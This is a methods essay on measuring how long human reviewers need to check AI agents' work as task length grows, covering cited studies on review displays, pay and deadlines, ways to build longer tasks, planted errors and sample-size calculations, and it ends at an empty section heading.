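A tool that shortens reviews may reduce the time a careful check takes, or it may only lead people to spend less time checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, 12 employees of a technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four using the agent's usual record of text and screenshots, and four using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence.

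When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, but the study is too small to rule out a real improvement or decline in accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Measuring only time would have made the new display look like a clear success.

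The confidence result matters for long work because people stop checking when they feel sure. In Lijo's experiment, some AI reviewers were told that 3% of their drafts had a wrong figure, when 30% did. They looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than reviewers that knew the true rate, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of their briefs, compared with none of the other group's.

Summaries may have a similar effect, and reviewers are likely to rely on them more as the record gets longer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary in an earlier study. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the comparison is rough. If reviewers read short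 work directly and long work through summaries, a low exponent could partly reflect errors that the summaries left out.

### How deadlines and pay bend the curve

Participants in the last of these studies had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and a timer turned red when the time was up. Any such limit flattens the curve of review time against task length. Suppose that reviewers need 15 minutes per hour of work to find 80% of the errors, but may spend at most an hour on a review. Tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours then take 15, 30, 60, 60 and 60 minutes to review, and the fitted exponent is 0.5. Reviewers find 80% of the errors in tasks of up to 4 hours, 55% in the 8-hour task and 33% in the 16-hour task.

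Evidence from patent offices suggests that time limits affect the quality of review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research that found that when a promotion reduces the hours examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

There seems to be no experiment on how pay affects the review-time exponent, but some effects are easy to predict. A flat fee works like a time limit that reviewers set for themselves. Someone who gets $100 per review and wants to earn at least $50 an hour will stop after two hours, however long the work is. If the fee is proportional to the task's length, the limit is too. For reviewers who always use all the time this limit allows, the exponent is 1 whether or not they have finished checking, because it reflects how they were paid.

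Hourly pay removes the reason to stop early but gives reviewers a reason to continue after they have stopped finding errors. The exponent stays the same if they stretch every review by the same percentage, falls if they round short reviews up to a full hour, and rises if they mainly stretch long reviews, where a manager would find the extra time hardest to notice.

A bonus for errors found per hour can be misleading in a less obvious way. Baum and colleagues offered three prizes of €200, drawn from the participants who found more errors per hour than the median. Early minutes find the most errors, so someone who wants to win should leave each change before finding everything. If each review also has a start-up time a, the number of errors found per hour is greatest when

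e^x = 1 + x + ra/L, where x = rT/L

For long work, this makes T roughly proportional to the square root of L. With the detection rates from the first example and a start-up time of 20 minutes, the best checking time rises from 14 minutes for a one-hour task to 71 minutes for a 16-hour task, an exponent of 0.58. The detection rate falls from 79% to 38%. The prizes were probably too small to explain the experiment's results, but they did reward the pattern it found.

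### Assigning the time

Experimenters can find out how much time a given standard needs by setting the review times themselves. Baum and colleagues note that many researchers fix the time because people trade speed for quality. To estimate an exponent, the experimenter needs several time budgets, and has to combine each one with every length and assign the combinations at random. The pieces contain planted errors, and each review is scored by the share the reviewer finds.

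The table shows invented results for budgets in proportion to length.

| Task length | 7.5 minutes per hour of work | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 46% | 70% | 91% |
| 16 hours | 37% | 60% | 84% |

If the time needed were proportional to length, each column would show the same detection rate in all three rows. Here the rates fall, so long work needs more than its proportional share of time. To estimate the exponent, the researcher can fit

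ln(−ln(1 − p)) = constant + θ ln T − φ ln L

where p is the detection rate, θ describes how quickly extra time finds more errors, and φ describes how much harder they are to find in longer work. Holding p constant gives T proportional to L^(φ/θ), so the exponent for time needed is φ/θ. In the table, θ is 1 and φ is 1.2. Finding 80% of the errors takes 15 minutes for the one-hour task, 79 minutes for the four-hour task and 7 hours for the 16-hour task.

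The number of planted errors limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose a study plants 100 errors in 1-hour pieces of work and 100 in 16-hour pieces, and allows 15 minutes of review per hour of work. If θ is known to be 1, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.13. With five errors per piece, the study needs 20 reviews at each length, and the 20 long reviews alone take 80 hours. Differences between reviewers would widen the margin, and estimating θ would require more than one time budget.

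Reviewers should know how much time they have before they start, because a person with four hours plans differently from one with thirty minutes. For the same reason, the study needs separate reviews with shorter time limits, and can't just record when each error is found in a four-hour review. Reviewers also have to use all of their time, even if they have already found enough errors to reject the work. The study should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who marks every line as suspicious will catch every error. Comparing detection rates between lengths is fair only if false alarms are about equally common.

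Letting another group of reviewers choose their own times would help. Their exponent would describe how the time they spend grows with task length, and the fitted formula would predict their detection rate at each length from their review times. If the errors they find match those predictions, the researcher can be more confident that the assigned budgets didn't change how people read. The formula is least reliable outside the range of detection rates in the experiment. Data between 37% and 96% are a weak basis for estimating the time needed to find 99.9% of the errors, which the stricter standard requires for a 160-hour task.

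## How can a task be made longer without being made harder?

An experiment on review time needs tasks that differ in length and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Tasks from real jobs rarely meet this condition, so the experimenter has to build suitable ones. Few researchers have tried this with human reviewers. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2007) found it surprising that code inspection experiments had never systematically varied the size of the inspected unit, although in one report from practice, inspectors found 72% more errors when units were smaller.

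### What stays constant?

Most methods start from a module, a self-contained unit of work of known length and difficulty. For example, a module might be a worksheet that calculates the repayments on one loan and has 20 distinct formulas. *Spreadsheet assurance by "control around" is a viable alternative* (Ettema, Janssen and de Swart, 2008) gives a rule of thumb of three minutes per distinct formula for an experienced auditor, so this sheet would take about an hour to check. A workbook with sixteen such sheets is sixteen times as long, but whether it is also harder depends on how difficulty is defined.

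Difficulty per module is constant if every sheet, done on its own, takes the same time to build and the same time to check. The experimenter needs sixteen interchangeable sheets to meet this condition.

A long workbook is as hard as a short one, taken as a whole, if the AI is equally likely to get either entirely correct. Suppose an AI gets each sheet right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then gets all sheets in a sixteen-sheet workbook right only 19% of the time. To match the 90% success rate of a one-sheet workbook, the long workbook needs much easier sheets, which the AI gets right 99.3% of the time. Easier sheets are probably also quicker to check. If they take 20% less time, a true exponent of 1 would be estimated as 0.92.

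Error density is constant if the number of errors per hour of work is the same at every task length. An experimenter can keep it constant by planting errors, for example an average of one for every four sheets. But error density doesn't measure how hard the errors are to find.

To estimate the review-time exponent, the experimenter should keep both the difficulty per module and the error density constant. She can't also keep the whole piece equally likely to be correct, because a longer piece with the same error density contains more errors.

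### Joining independent modules

The simplest way to lengthen a task is to put unrelated modules together. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Marathoner* to train an AI coding agent. They turned large code changes from public projects into tasks, picked five at random and joined their instructions. Each project keeps its own automatic tests, so an agent can do the five tasks one after another without coordinating them, although the researchers describe the result as requiring coordination across several large projects. METR would count this as five shorter tasks.

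If a task is made longer by joining unrelated modules, the reviewer needs start-up time for each one. The exponent is then close to 1, even if ordinary tasks of the same lengths would give a lower one. The same thing happens when a company records several separate tasks as one project. The experimenter can reduce this problem by taking all the modules from one setting. For example, sixteen loans to the same company under the same accounting rules share their background but need not share any figures.

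Joining modules may also change how much attention each one gets. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI models, which received the same mathematics problems alone, as one of several subtasks, or inside a long input. In the last two conditions, the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem), and their accuracy on olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15%. Token counts are at best a loose analogue of a person's review time. If human reviewers behaved similarly, their exponent for time spent would fall, but this would reflect the reviewers' behavior rather than a flaw in the materials.

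### Extending a chain of equal steps

In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before. In a loan schedule, for example, each year's opening balance is the previous year's closing balance. Extending the loan from 5 to 40 years adds 35 steps of the same kind.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, lengthened a task for AI models by repeating the same simple step. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. No step required planning or outside knowledge. The researchers could set the task's length exactly because it was the number of turns times the number of words per turn.

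Nearly all the models got the first step right, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause, since later answers got worse when Sinha and colleagues edited the record to contain more wrong totals. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

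Steps that look equally hard may not be equally hard for the AI that does them. If errors become more common later in a chain, long chains have a higher error density than short ones. An experimenter can prevent this by starting from correct work and planting errors in it.

Other chains are closer to real work. *h1* (2025) links short mathematics problems so that later ones depend on earlier results. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) repeats one operation on a data structure, and distinguishes the number of successive operations from the size of the input. The same distinction applies to reviewers. Extending one loan to 40 years adds calculations but hardly any background reading, while including 40 more loan agreements adds both.

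Steps can depend on each other without each one taking longer to review. An auditor can check the formula for year 7 in a spreadsheet by taking the balance for year 6 as given. If she also traced how far each error spreads, her work would grow faster than the number of steps, so the study should time this diagnosis separately. The study should also count an error only in the cell where it starts, as Aurigemma and Panko (2010) did in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*.

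### Enlarging a template

Researchers can lengthen a task by adding more items of the same kind, such as 200 accounts to reconcile instead of 20, or 40 functions to port to another programming language instead of five. The difficulty of each item stays nearly constant, but a reviewer may not have to check every item.

According to Ettema and colleagues, auditing software reduces a typical spreadsheet with thousands of cells to between 500 and 1,500 distinct formulas. If the template copies one formula down 200 rows, the auditor checks it once, and the time she spends checking formulas hardly depends on the number of rows. If each added year gets its own worksheet, the formulas that combine the years refer to more and more sheets, and each sheet can add distinct formulas. The same forecast could therefore produce an exponent near 0 or near 1, depending on its layout. Even separate worksheets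 may add little review time if they are copies. *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments* (2008) recommends testing one master sheet and using software to find the copies that differ from it.

Repetition also makes people faster, so a skilled person takes less than twenty times as long to do twenty account reconciliations as to do one. Suppose the time to do n reconciliations grows as n^0.9 and the time to review them grows as n^0.8. Review time then grows as task length to the power β = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, but a researcher who measures length by the number of reconciliations would report 0.8. Researchers should therefore time people on the whole task instead of multiplying the time for one item.

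Even without a template, the number of parts can be a poor measure of length. Colver (2011), in *Drivers of the Cost of Spreadsheet Audit*, analysed 75 audits by Operis, a firm that checks the financial models behind large infrastructure projects. The number of unique formulas and file size each explained only 1% of the variation in hours, while the number of versions the client submitted explained 27%. Auditors saw an average of 8.1 versions of each model, so the hours include repeated reviews after repairs and are a poor measure of review time as defined here.

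Another of Colver's explanations also applies to a single review. Operis independently recalculates the revenue, costs, taxes and debt and compares the results with the client's, rather than reading every formula. This takes about the same time however many formulas the client used, and the number of formulas depends heavily on the modeller's style. Operis's rewrites of some competitors' models were often as much as three times more compact. Colver also excluded later audits of a shared template from the sample because they could reuse earlier work. An experiment that enlarges a template would include that saving, so its exponent would apply only to repetitive work.

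### Adding correct but irrelevant material

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) lengthened the input without changing the problem. They wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts, for example that a man is in a certain room and that the room has a marble floor. They kept the question and the two paragraphs containing these facts the same, and added other text to extend the input from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. The added text could not contradict the facts, and they controlled where the two paragraphs appeared.

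Levy and colleagues tried three kinds of padding: copies of the key paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, and passages from books. Average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Accuracy fell even when the padding only repeated the relevant facts. The book passages usually lowered accuracy more than the paragraphs from other questions, although the researchers had expected the book passages to be easier to ignore.

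Adding blank space can also make a task harder. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted up to 30,000 blank tokens between a problem and its question. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude 3.5's accuracy fell by 68 percentage points and GPT-4o's fell by one.

People can skip blank pages, so an experiment on reviewers needs more plausible padding. The loan workbook could include correct tables of historical exchange rates that no formula uses. An auditor who notices that the tables are unused may ignore them all, and her review time then mostly reflects how quickly she noticed. It is also doubtful that the padded workbook is a longer task, since L hardly changes if a skilled person could paste in the tables in a minute. Error density falls too if all the errors are in the original sheets. Padding is therefore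 a poor way to estimate β, though it is a good way to measure how long reviewers spend searching through material.

None of these AI experiments timed a human reviewer. Their methods can still guide the design of study materials, and their results show that a change meant to affect only length can affect other things.

### Splitting one change into two

The remaining method is to divide a long piece into parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) reports what is probably the closest human experiment to the one needed here. The researchers randomly gave half of their 28 participants (12 professional developers and 16 graduate students) a code change as one pull request, and the other half the same change as two.

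The program was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, about 3,000 lines long. Participants first added three small features to it so that they would know the code before reviewing it. The change they reviewed had about 100 lines in seven files. One part gave an enemy its behaviour, and the other moved a method shared by all the enemies to a single place. The researchers had planted three defects. They measured active review time from screen recordings, leaving out breaks.

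| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The recordings show that reviewers of the split change opened more related files before commenting, which may have been the reason for this difference. But di Biase and colleagues tested six outcomes of the review, including the time to find the first and second defects, and did not correct for multiple tests. With six independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur about one time in six.

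These times give a rough estimate of the exponent β. If the two parts were equally long and the power law holds, the time for the whole divided by the total time for the parts is 2^(β − 1). The ratio here is 1.06, so β is about 1.09. Based on the reported scatter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the finding of no significant difference in time is compatible with both strongly sublinear and strongly superlinear growth.

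Narrowing the margin to ±0.1 would take about 300 people in each group. Splitting the work into more parts would take far fewer people. If total times varied as much as they did in this experiment, comparing a whole task with sixteen separate parts would give a margin of about ±0.12 with only 28 people.

The other problems would remain even with more participants. The same person reviewed both pull requests, so they probably needed less time to get started on the second. The two parts also had different purposes, so splitting the change made each part clearer as well as shorter. This design suited di Biase and colleagues, who wanted to know whether programmers should separate unrelated changes. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to split work with a single purpose and give the parts to different reviewers.

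Splitting a task in two just once cannot show the shape of the curve relating review time to task length. Reviewing the two parts together saves the time needed to start a second review, but may add time for checking the parts against each other. If these effects are equally large, the total time doesn't change.

### How many errors, and where?

If every piece contains exactly one planted error, a sixteen-sheet workbook has one sixteenth of the error density of a single sheet. Planting errors in proportion to length keeps the average density constant, but then almost every long workbook contains an error. If each sheet has a 25% chance of containing an error, 75% of single sheets are flawless but only 1% of sixteen-sheet workbooks are. Reviewers could soon guess that they should reject anything long. Asking them to list all the errors, instead of accepting or rejecting the work, makes that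 guess useless. The experimenter could also include some flawless long workbooks and accept a slightly lower error density.

The position of an error affects whether reviewers find it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change with five files. They planted one bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. Reviewers found a mistake in a discount rule 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last. For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

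An error's position may matter more in long work, because reviewers have to spread their attention over more files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Comments are only a rough sign of attention. Still, an experimenter who puts the error near the beginning of short pieces and near the end of long ones would confuse the effect of position with that of length. Experimenters should choose positions at random, separately for the early, middle and late parts of each piece.

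### Are planted errors realistic?

People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define, according to research that Aurigemma and Panko review. To avoid this, Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets that students had built from a written description of a company, which contained 97 accidental errors. Other students found 56% of these errors. Studies with planted errors report similar detection rates, so planted errors may be good enough for estimating a rough average.

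However, detection rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of error. In the students' spreadsheets, 84% of the errors were planning errors, where the builder had the wrong calculation in mind, and inspectors found 48% of these. They found 69% of the errors in which the builder had the right plan but typed the wrong thing. In an earlier experiment by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe, 65 people looked for 15 planted errors and found one type 2% of the time and another 58%.

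The mix of error types therefore has to be the same at every length. Typing errors are the easiest to produce in large numbers, so an experimenter who needs dozens of errors for the long workbooks may rely on them more there. Reviewers would then find a larger share of the errors in long work for a reason unrelated to length. It is better to get the errors from the AI itself. The experimenter can have it build each module many times, keep one correct version and one with a serious mistake, and choose at random which version goes into each piece.

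### Checking that difficulty stayed constant

The basic check is to have people do and review each module on its own. Levy and colleagues similarly tested the models on the shortest version of each question, so they knew most failures on the longer versions didn't come from the question itself. Fregnan and colleagues ran four rounds of pilot studies with 15 people. They also kept all five files between 44 and 63 lines and made sure the two files with bugs were unrelated.

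Modules that look alike will still differ in how long they take to review. Suppose the logs of their review times have a standard deviation of 0.4, and an experiment uses eight modules as single-module tasks and 128 others to build eight sixteen-module tasks. Chance differences between the modules then give the estimated exponent a 95% margin of error of about ±0.10, however many people review them. The experimenter can remove this source of error by using the same modules at both lengths, giving each module alone to some reviewers and as part of a longer task to others, with nobody seeing the same module twice.

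If a module takes less time to review inside the long workbook than alone, the researcher should not adjust the materials to remove that difference, because the experiment is meant to measure it. She must check difficulty using modules reviewed alone, or her adjustments will remove the effect of length along with the flaws in the materials.

The completion time of the long piece must also be measured separately. Sixteen one-hour modules done in a row may take a person 13 hours because she gets used to them, or 18 because she gets tired. If reviewing all sixteen takes sixteen times as long as reviewing one, the exponent is 1.08 with a length of 13 hours and 0.96 with a length of 18.

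### Reviewers who learn the pattern

The exponent should include the effect of practice within a long review, but not the effect of learning how the experiment is set up. For example, a reviewer may notice that no sheet has two errors, or that the error is always in the interest rate, and stop looking as soon as she has found it.

To guard against this, Fregnan and colleagues did not tell participants that the code contained planted bugs, and they used two unrelated bugs so that nobody would concentrate on one kind. Afterwards they tested whether people who had found one bug were more or less likely to find the other, and saw no sign of either. A study with long pieces of work needs more variety, including some modules with several errors and many with none.

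Asking reviewers whether they noticed a pattern is not enough. About three quarters of participants in that experiment thought a bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it, although for one of the bugs it clearly had. A better test is to give some reviewers a series of separate modules with the same kinds of planted errors. If they become much faster and still find as many errors, they may have learned the pattern. To distinguish learning the pattern from ordinary practice, the experimenter can end the series with a module that has a new kind of error in an unusual place. Reviewers who have learned only how the work is organised should still find it.

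### Real long tasks are not stacks of modules

The most serious objection is that a week-long project differs from forty one-hour tasks. An early decision in a project shapes everything after it, and the worst errors may be contradictions between parts or things nobody thought to include. Independent modules can't contradict each other in this way. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their chains, which allow only one correct plan, while real tasks may allow several. A reviewer of a real task may therefore have to judge an approach she would not have chosen, which may take longer than checking its steps.

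The best reply is that modular tasks provide a baseline for how review time grows when the parts don't have to agree with each other. The experimenter can then add links in known numbers, for example by making the interest rate on one sheet determine the repayments on three others. If the modules, the errors and the reviewers' instructions stay the same, any additional review time comes from the links. A collection of real projects can't provide this comparison, because its long tasks usually differ from its short ones in difficulty and subject as well as the number of links.

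This reply doesn't justify using the baseline exponent to forecast the review of real projects. The experimenter also needs a few real long tasks for that. Suppose the results for linked modules predict four hours of review for a real 16-hour task, but equally thorough reviewers take nine. The five-hour gap is an estimate of the review time that the modules leave out, although the experimenter can't tell from one task whether the extra time comes from its length or from some other difficulty.

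## Which experiment would tell the three models apart?

Unlike the linear model, the fixed-cost model includes start-up time. Only the interaction model includes time for cross-checking. An experimenter can look for both kinds of time with just two tasks, by having people review them separately and as one piece.

### Joining two tasks

Suppose one group of reviewers checks task A, another checks task B, and a third checks A and B as a single piece whose two halves have to agree. Under the interaction model, the joined piece takes

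T(A + B) = a + b(L_A + L_B) + c(L_A + L_B)²

The total length is the same either way, so the b terms cancel when we subtract T(A) and T(B). What remains is

T(A + B) − T(A) − T(B) = −a + 2cL_A L_B

Reviewing tasks A and B together saves one start-up but adds the work of checking A against B. The difference between the joint review time and the sum of the two separate times is zero under the linear model and −a at every length under the fixed-cost model. Under the interaction model, it rises with the product of the two lengths.

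With the invented values used before, a = 20 minutes and c = 0.0001 per minute, joining two one-hour tasks saves about 19 minutes of review, and joining two eight-hour tasks adds about 26. The difference changes sign when each task is about 5.3 hours long. Under a power law, the difference for two equal tasks is kL^β(2^β − 2), which has the same sign at every length, negative if β is below 1 and positive if β is above 1. A change of sign would therefore rule out a power law with a single exponent.

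One pair of lengths can't separate a from c. The 19-minute saving fits a = 20 and c = 0.0001, but it fits a = 19.3 and c = 0 just as well, or a = 30 and c = 0.0015. A second pair with a different product of lengths supplies the missing equation. If D₁ and D₂ are the two differences and P₁ and P₂ the two products, then

c = (D₂ − D₁) / (2(P₂ − P₁)) and a = 2cP₁ − D₁

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) comes close to a joining comparison for AI work. People checked an AI agent's work on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, either only at the end or at intermediate points as well. With intermediate checks, each check took 38% less time because people had to consider only the most recent steps, but the checks took longer in total than a single check at the end. Joining therefore saved review time, as one would expect if start-up takes more time than cross-checking in tasks that last a few minutes.

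That study also shows why the experiment should count only the time spent judging. Intermediate checks shortened the whole task by 13.5%, but the saving came from less diagnosis and rework. It was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. A joining comparison is cleaner with correct work because there are no errors to diagnose or fix.

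The Pac-Man experiment by di Biase and colleagues was too small to show whether joining two reviews saves time, but it suggests that starting each review takes extra time. Reviewers with two pull requests took 388 seconds on average to get from the first defect to the second, compared with 263 for those with one. Di Biase and colleagues believe that switching between pull requests caused the delay, but only six people in each group found a second defect, and the difference has a p-value of 0.17.

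Review times in their data had a standard deviation of about 44% of the mean. If this holds at every length, 17 reviews each of A, B and the joined piece give an 80% chance of detecting the 19-minute saving for one-hour tasks at the usual 5% significance level. Joining takes far more reviewing to measure cross-checking than to measure start-up, because the 26-minute increase for eight-hour tasks is only 9% of a five-hour review. Detecting that increase would take about 290 reviews of each piece, or 2,800 hours.

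### Switching the links on and off

Cross-checking is easier to detect by comparing the same modules with and without links than by joining two shorter pieces. Joining two eight-module pieces adds only the 64 pairs of modules that lie on opposite sides of the join, and the start-up time saved hides part of the time spent checking them. Linking the modules of an unlinked sixteen-module piece adds 120 pairs to check without changing its length.

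The full design varies the length of the pieces, the links between their modules, and whether the work is correct. Each piece has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 one-hour modules, built as the previous section describes. The modules have either no links or dense links, meaning that every module contains a figure that must agree with one in each of the others. The work is either correct or has one serious error at a random position. This makes 20 kinds of piece.

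The table gives the review time in minutes for each kind, using the same invented values, with 12 minutes of checking per module and 43 seconds per linked pair (c = 0.0001). Reviewers who stop at the error get halfway through on average, and they check each module against the earlier ones as they reach it.

| Model | What the reviewer does | 1 module | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
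| Linear | Reads everything | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| Linear | Stops at the error | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Fixed-cost | Reads everything | 32 | 44 | 68 | 116 | 212 |
| Fixed-cost | Stops at the error | 26 | 32 | 44 | 68 | 116 |
| Interaction, dense links | Reads everything | 32 | 45 | 72 | 136 | 298 |
| Interaction, dense links | Stops at the error | 26 | 32 | 45 | 74 | 144 |

Under the linear and fixed-cost models, links do not change review time. Without links, the interaction model predicts the same times as the fixed-cost model. Correct work contains no error to stop at, so only the "reads everything" rows apply to it.

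Review times for the correct, unlinked pieces show the effect of start-up time. Sixteen modules take 16 times as long as one under the linear model, but only 6.6 times as long if each review has a 20-minute start-up. The difference in review time between linked and unlinked pieces shows the effect of cross-checking. Under the interaction model, this difference is 0, 1, 4, 20 and 86 minutes at the five lengths. Its size alone is not enough to support that model, because growth would stay linear if links added a steady five minutes per module.

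Links may also make the task itself take longer, as well as the review. If a skilled person needs 20 hours instead of 16 to build the linked workbook, the extra four hours alone account for 48 of the 86 minutes under the fixed-cost model. The experimenter therefore has to time people doing the linked tasks as well, and use those times as L.

### Where early stopping would show

The researcher can apply the slope test for early stopping to the correct and faulty pieces. Each additional module adds 12 minutes to the review of a correct unlinked piece. If reviewers stop at the error, it should add only 6 minutes to the review of a faulty unlinked piece.

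She needs to test several lengths to tell the models apart. Under the fixed-cost model with stopping, a correct piece takes 1.2 times as long to review as a faulty one at one module and 1.8 times as long at sixteen, even though the slopes differ by a factor of exactly 2. A control experiment in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* used only one display size, 24 items, so it can't separate the time per item from the time spent on everything else. People took 11.9 seconds when the target was absent and 6.17 when it was present, a ratio of 1.9, which is consistent with stopping halfway.

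In the paper's main experiment, the software secretly put a target where the person was about to look, after either two or four seconds. When targets appeared sooner, people also gave up about 0.65 seconds earlier on displays that had no target. If reviewers behave similarly, planting easy errors in the faulty pieces would shorten reviews of the correct pieces, and the exponent is estimated from those reviews. The planted errors should therefore be about as hard to find as the AI's own.

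Half the pieces of each length contain one error, so reviewers can't tell from a piece's length whether it is faulty, but error density falls as length increases. This doesn't affect the exponent, which is estimated from the correct pieces. The share of reviewers who find the error at each length still shows whether they check long work as thoroughly as short work.

### How many reviews?

If the reviews are independent, the standard error of a slope fitted to the logarithms is

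standard error = σ / (√n × s)

where σ is the scatter in log review time at a given length, n is the number of reviews and s is the standard deviation of log length. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

Suppose σ is 0.8 and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.05, so that she can distinguish an exponent of 1 from one of 0.9. She then needs 256/s² reviews. If task lengths are spread evenly on a log scale from 15 minutes to 16 hours, s is 1.20 and about 180 reviews are enough. If they are spread from one hour to four, s is 0.40 and she needs about 1,600.

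*So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) makes the same point for economists. Tripling the variance of the treatment improves precision exactly as much as tripling the sample, but most discussions of precision focus on sample size, which is perhaps the most expensive thing to increase. In a review experiment, increasing the variance has less of an advantage over enlarging the sample, because a wider range of task lengths means longer reviews.

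The number of reviews needed depends just as much on σ. The scatter in the Pac-Man experiment corresponds to a σ of about 0.42, which would reduce the number from 180 to about 50. But everyone in that experiment reviewed the same change after the same training, so 0.42 doesn't include differences between pieces of work.

Reviews by the same person aren't independent, and neither are reviews of the same piece. List and colleagues give the standard correction for experiments in which everyone in a group gets the same treatment. With m observations per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the required sample grows by a factor of

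1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 18 people do ten reviews each, with each person assigned tasks of a single length, and differences between people account for a quarter of the variance. The variance of the estimate is then 3.25 times what it would be if the reviews were independent. The 180 reviews therefore give as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.09 instead of 0.05.

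*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) applies this kind of correction to a result on AI code review. The draft title claimed that detection of planted defects had doubled, but that claim was dropped from the title once the analysis accounted for clustering. No comparison was then significant, and results differed between runs of an identical design by more than the supposed effect.

A crossed design, in which every reviewer gets all five lengths, avoids most of the loss. But if the exponent varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% margin of error with 24 reviewers can't fall below 0.12, however many pieces each reviews.

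### Which lengths?

The best design for estimating a slope puts half the reviews at the shortest task length and half at the longest, which makes s as large as the range allows. For a range of 15 minutes to 16 hours, this reduces the required number of reviews from 180 to about 60.

Measuring only the smallest and largest pieces also makes the three models harder to tell apart. Under the fixed-cost model, reviews of one and 16 modules take 32 and 212 minutes. A power law with an exponent of about 0.68 fits both times. A four-module review would take 68 minutes under the fixed-cost model and 82 under the power law, but data from the two ends alone can't show which is right.

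List and colleagues compare ways of dividing a sample among a short, a middle and a long treatment. An efficiency of 0.5 means a design needs twice as many observations as the best one for the same purpose.

| Share short / middle / long | Efficiency for the slope | Efficiency for curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.50 | 1 |

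By the same calculation, five evenly spaced lengths with equal numbers of reviews have efficiencies of 0.5 for the slope and 0.7 for curvature, so three equal groups do better on both. But the efficiencies for curvature assume the curve is a parabola, and with five lengths the researcher can check where it bends. She can also leave one length out of the fit and test the prediction for it.

Some statisticians would advise against testing any middle lengths. Gelman (2008) considered whether an experimenter should measure a response at an intermediate dose, and found that measuring only at the two extremes is usually best unless the sample is very large. With a moderate sample, curvature will be hard to detect anyway, and the middle observations make the estimated linear effect less precise. This advice suits studies where curvature is a secondary question, whereas here it is the main one because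 the forecast for long tasks depends on it. Even so, curvature will still be hard to detect with a moderate sample.

The theory of discriminating designs gives an idea of the sample size needed. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) explains the approach, which goes back to Atkinson and Fedorov. The researcher assumes that one model, with fixed parameters, is true and chooses the design that maximizes the gap between that model and the closest-fitting version of its rival.

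If the fixed-cost model with a 20-minute start-up is true, the best design for telling it apart from a power law puts 27% of the reviews at one-hour tasks, half at 3.6-hour tasks and 23% at 16-hour tasks. This assumes that tasks range from one to 16 hours and that the scatter in log time is constant. Even with this design, the closest power law differs from the fixed-cost model by only about 10%. With a σ of 0.8, the researcher needs about 540 reviews for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit.

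*Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) warns that such designs are sensitive to the assumed parameters. Here, assuming a start-up of 5 minutes instead of 20 hardly changes the lengths (the middle one moves from 3.6 hours to 3.2), but it raises the required number of reviews to about 2,400. A researcher who doesn't know *a* can therefore still choose sensible lengths, but she can't know whether her sample is big enough.

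### What would it cost?

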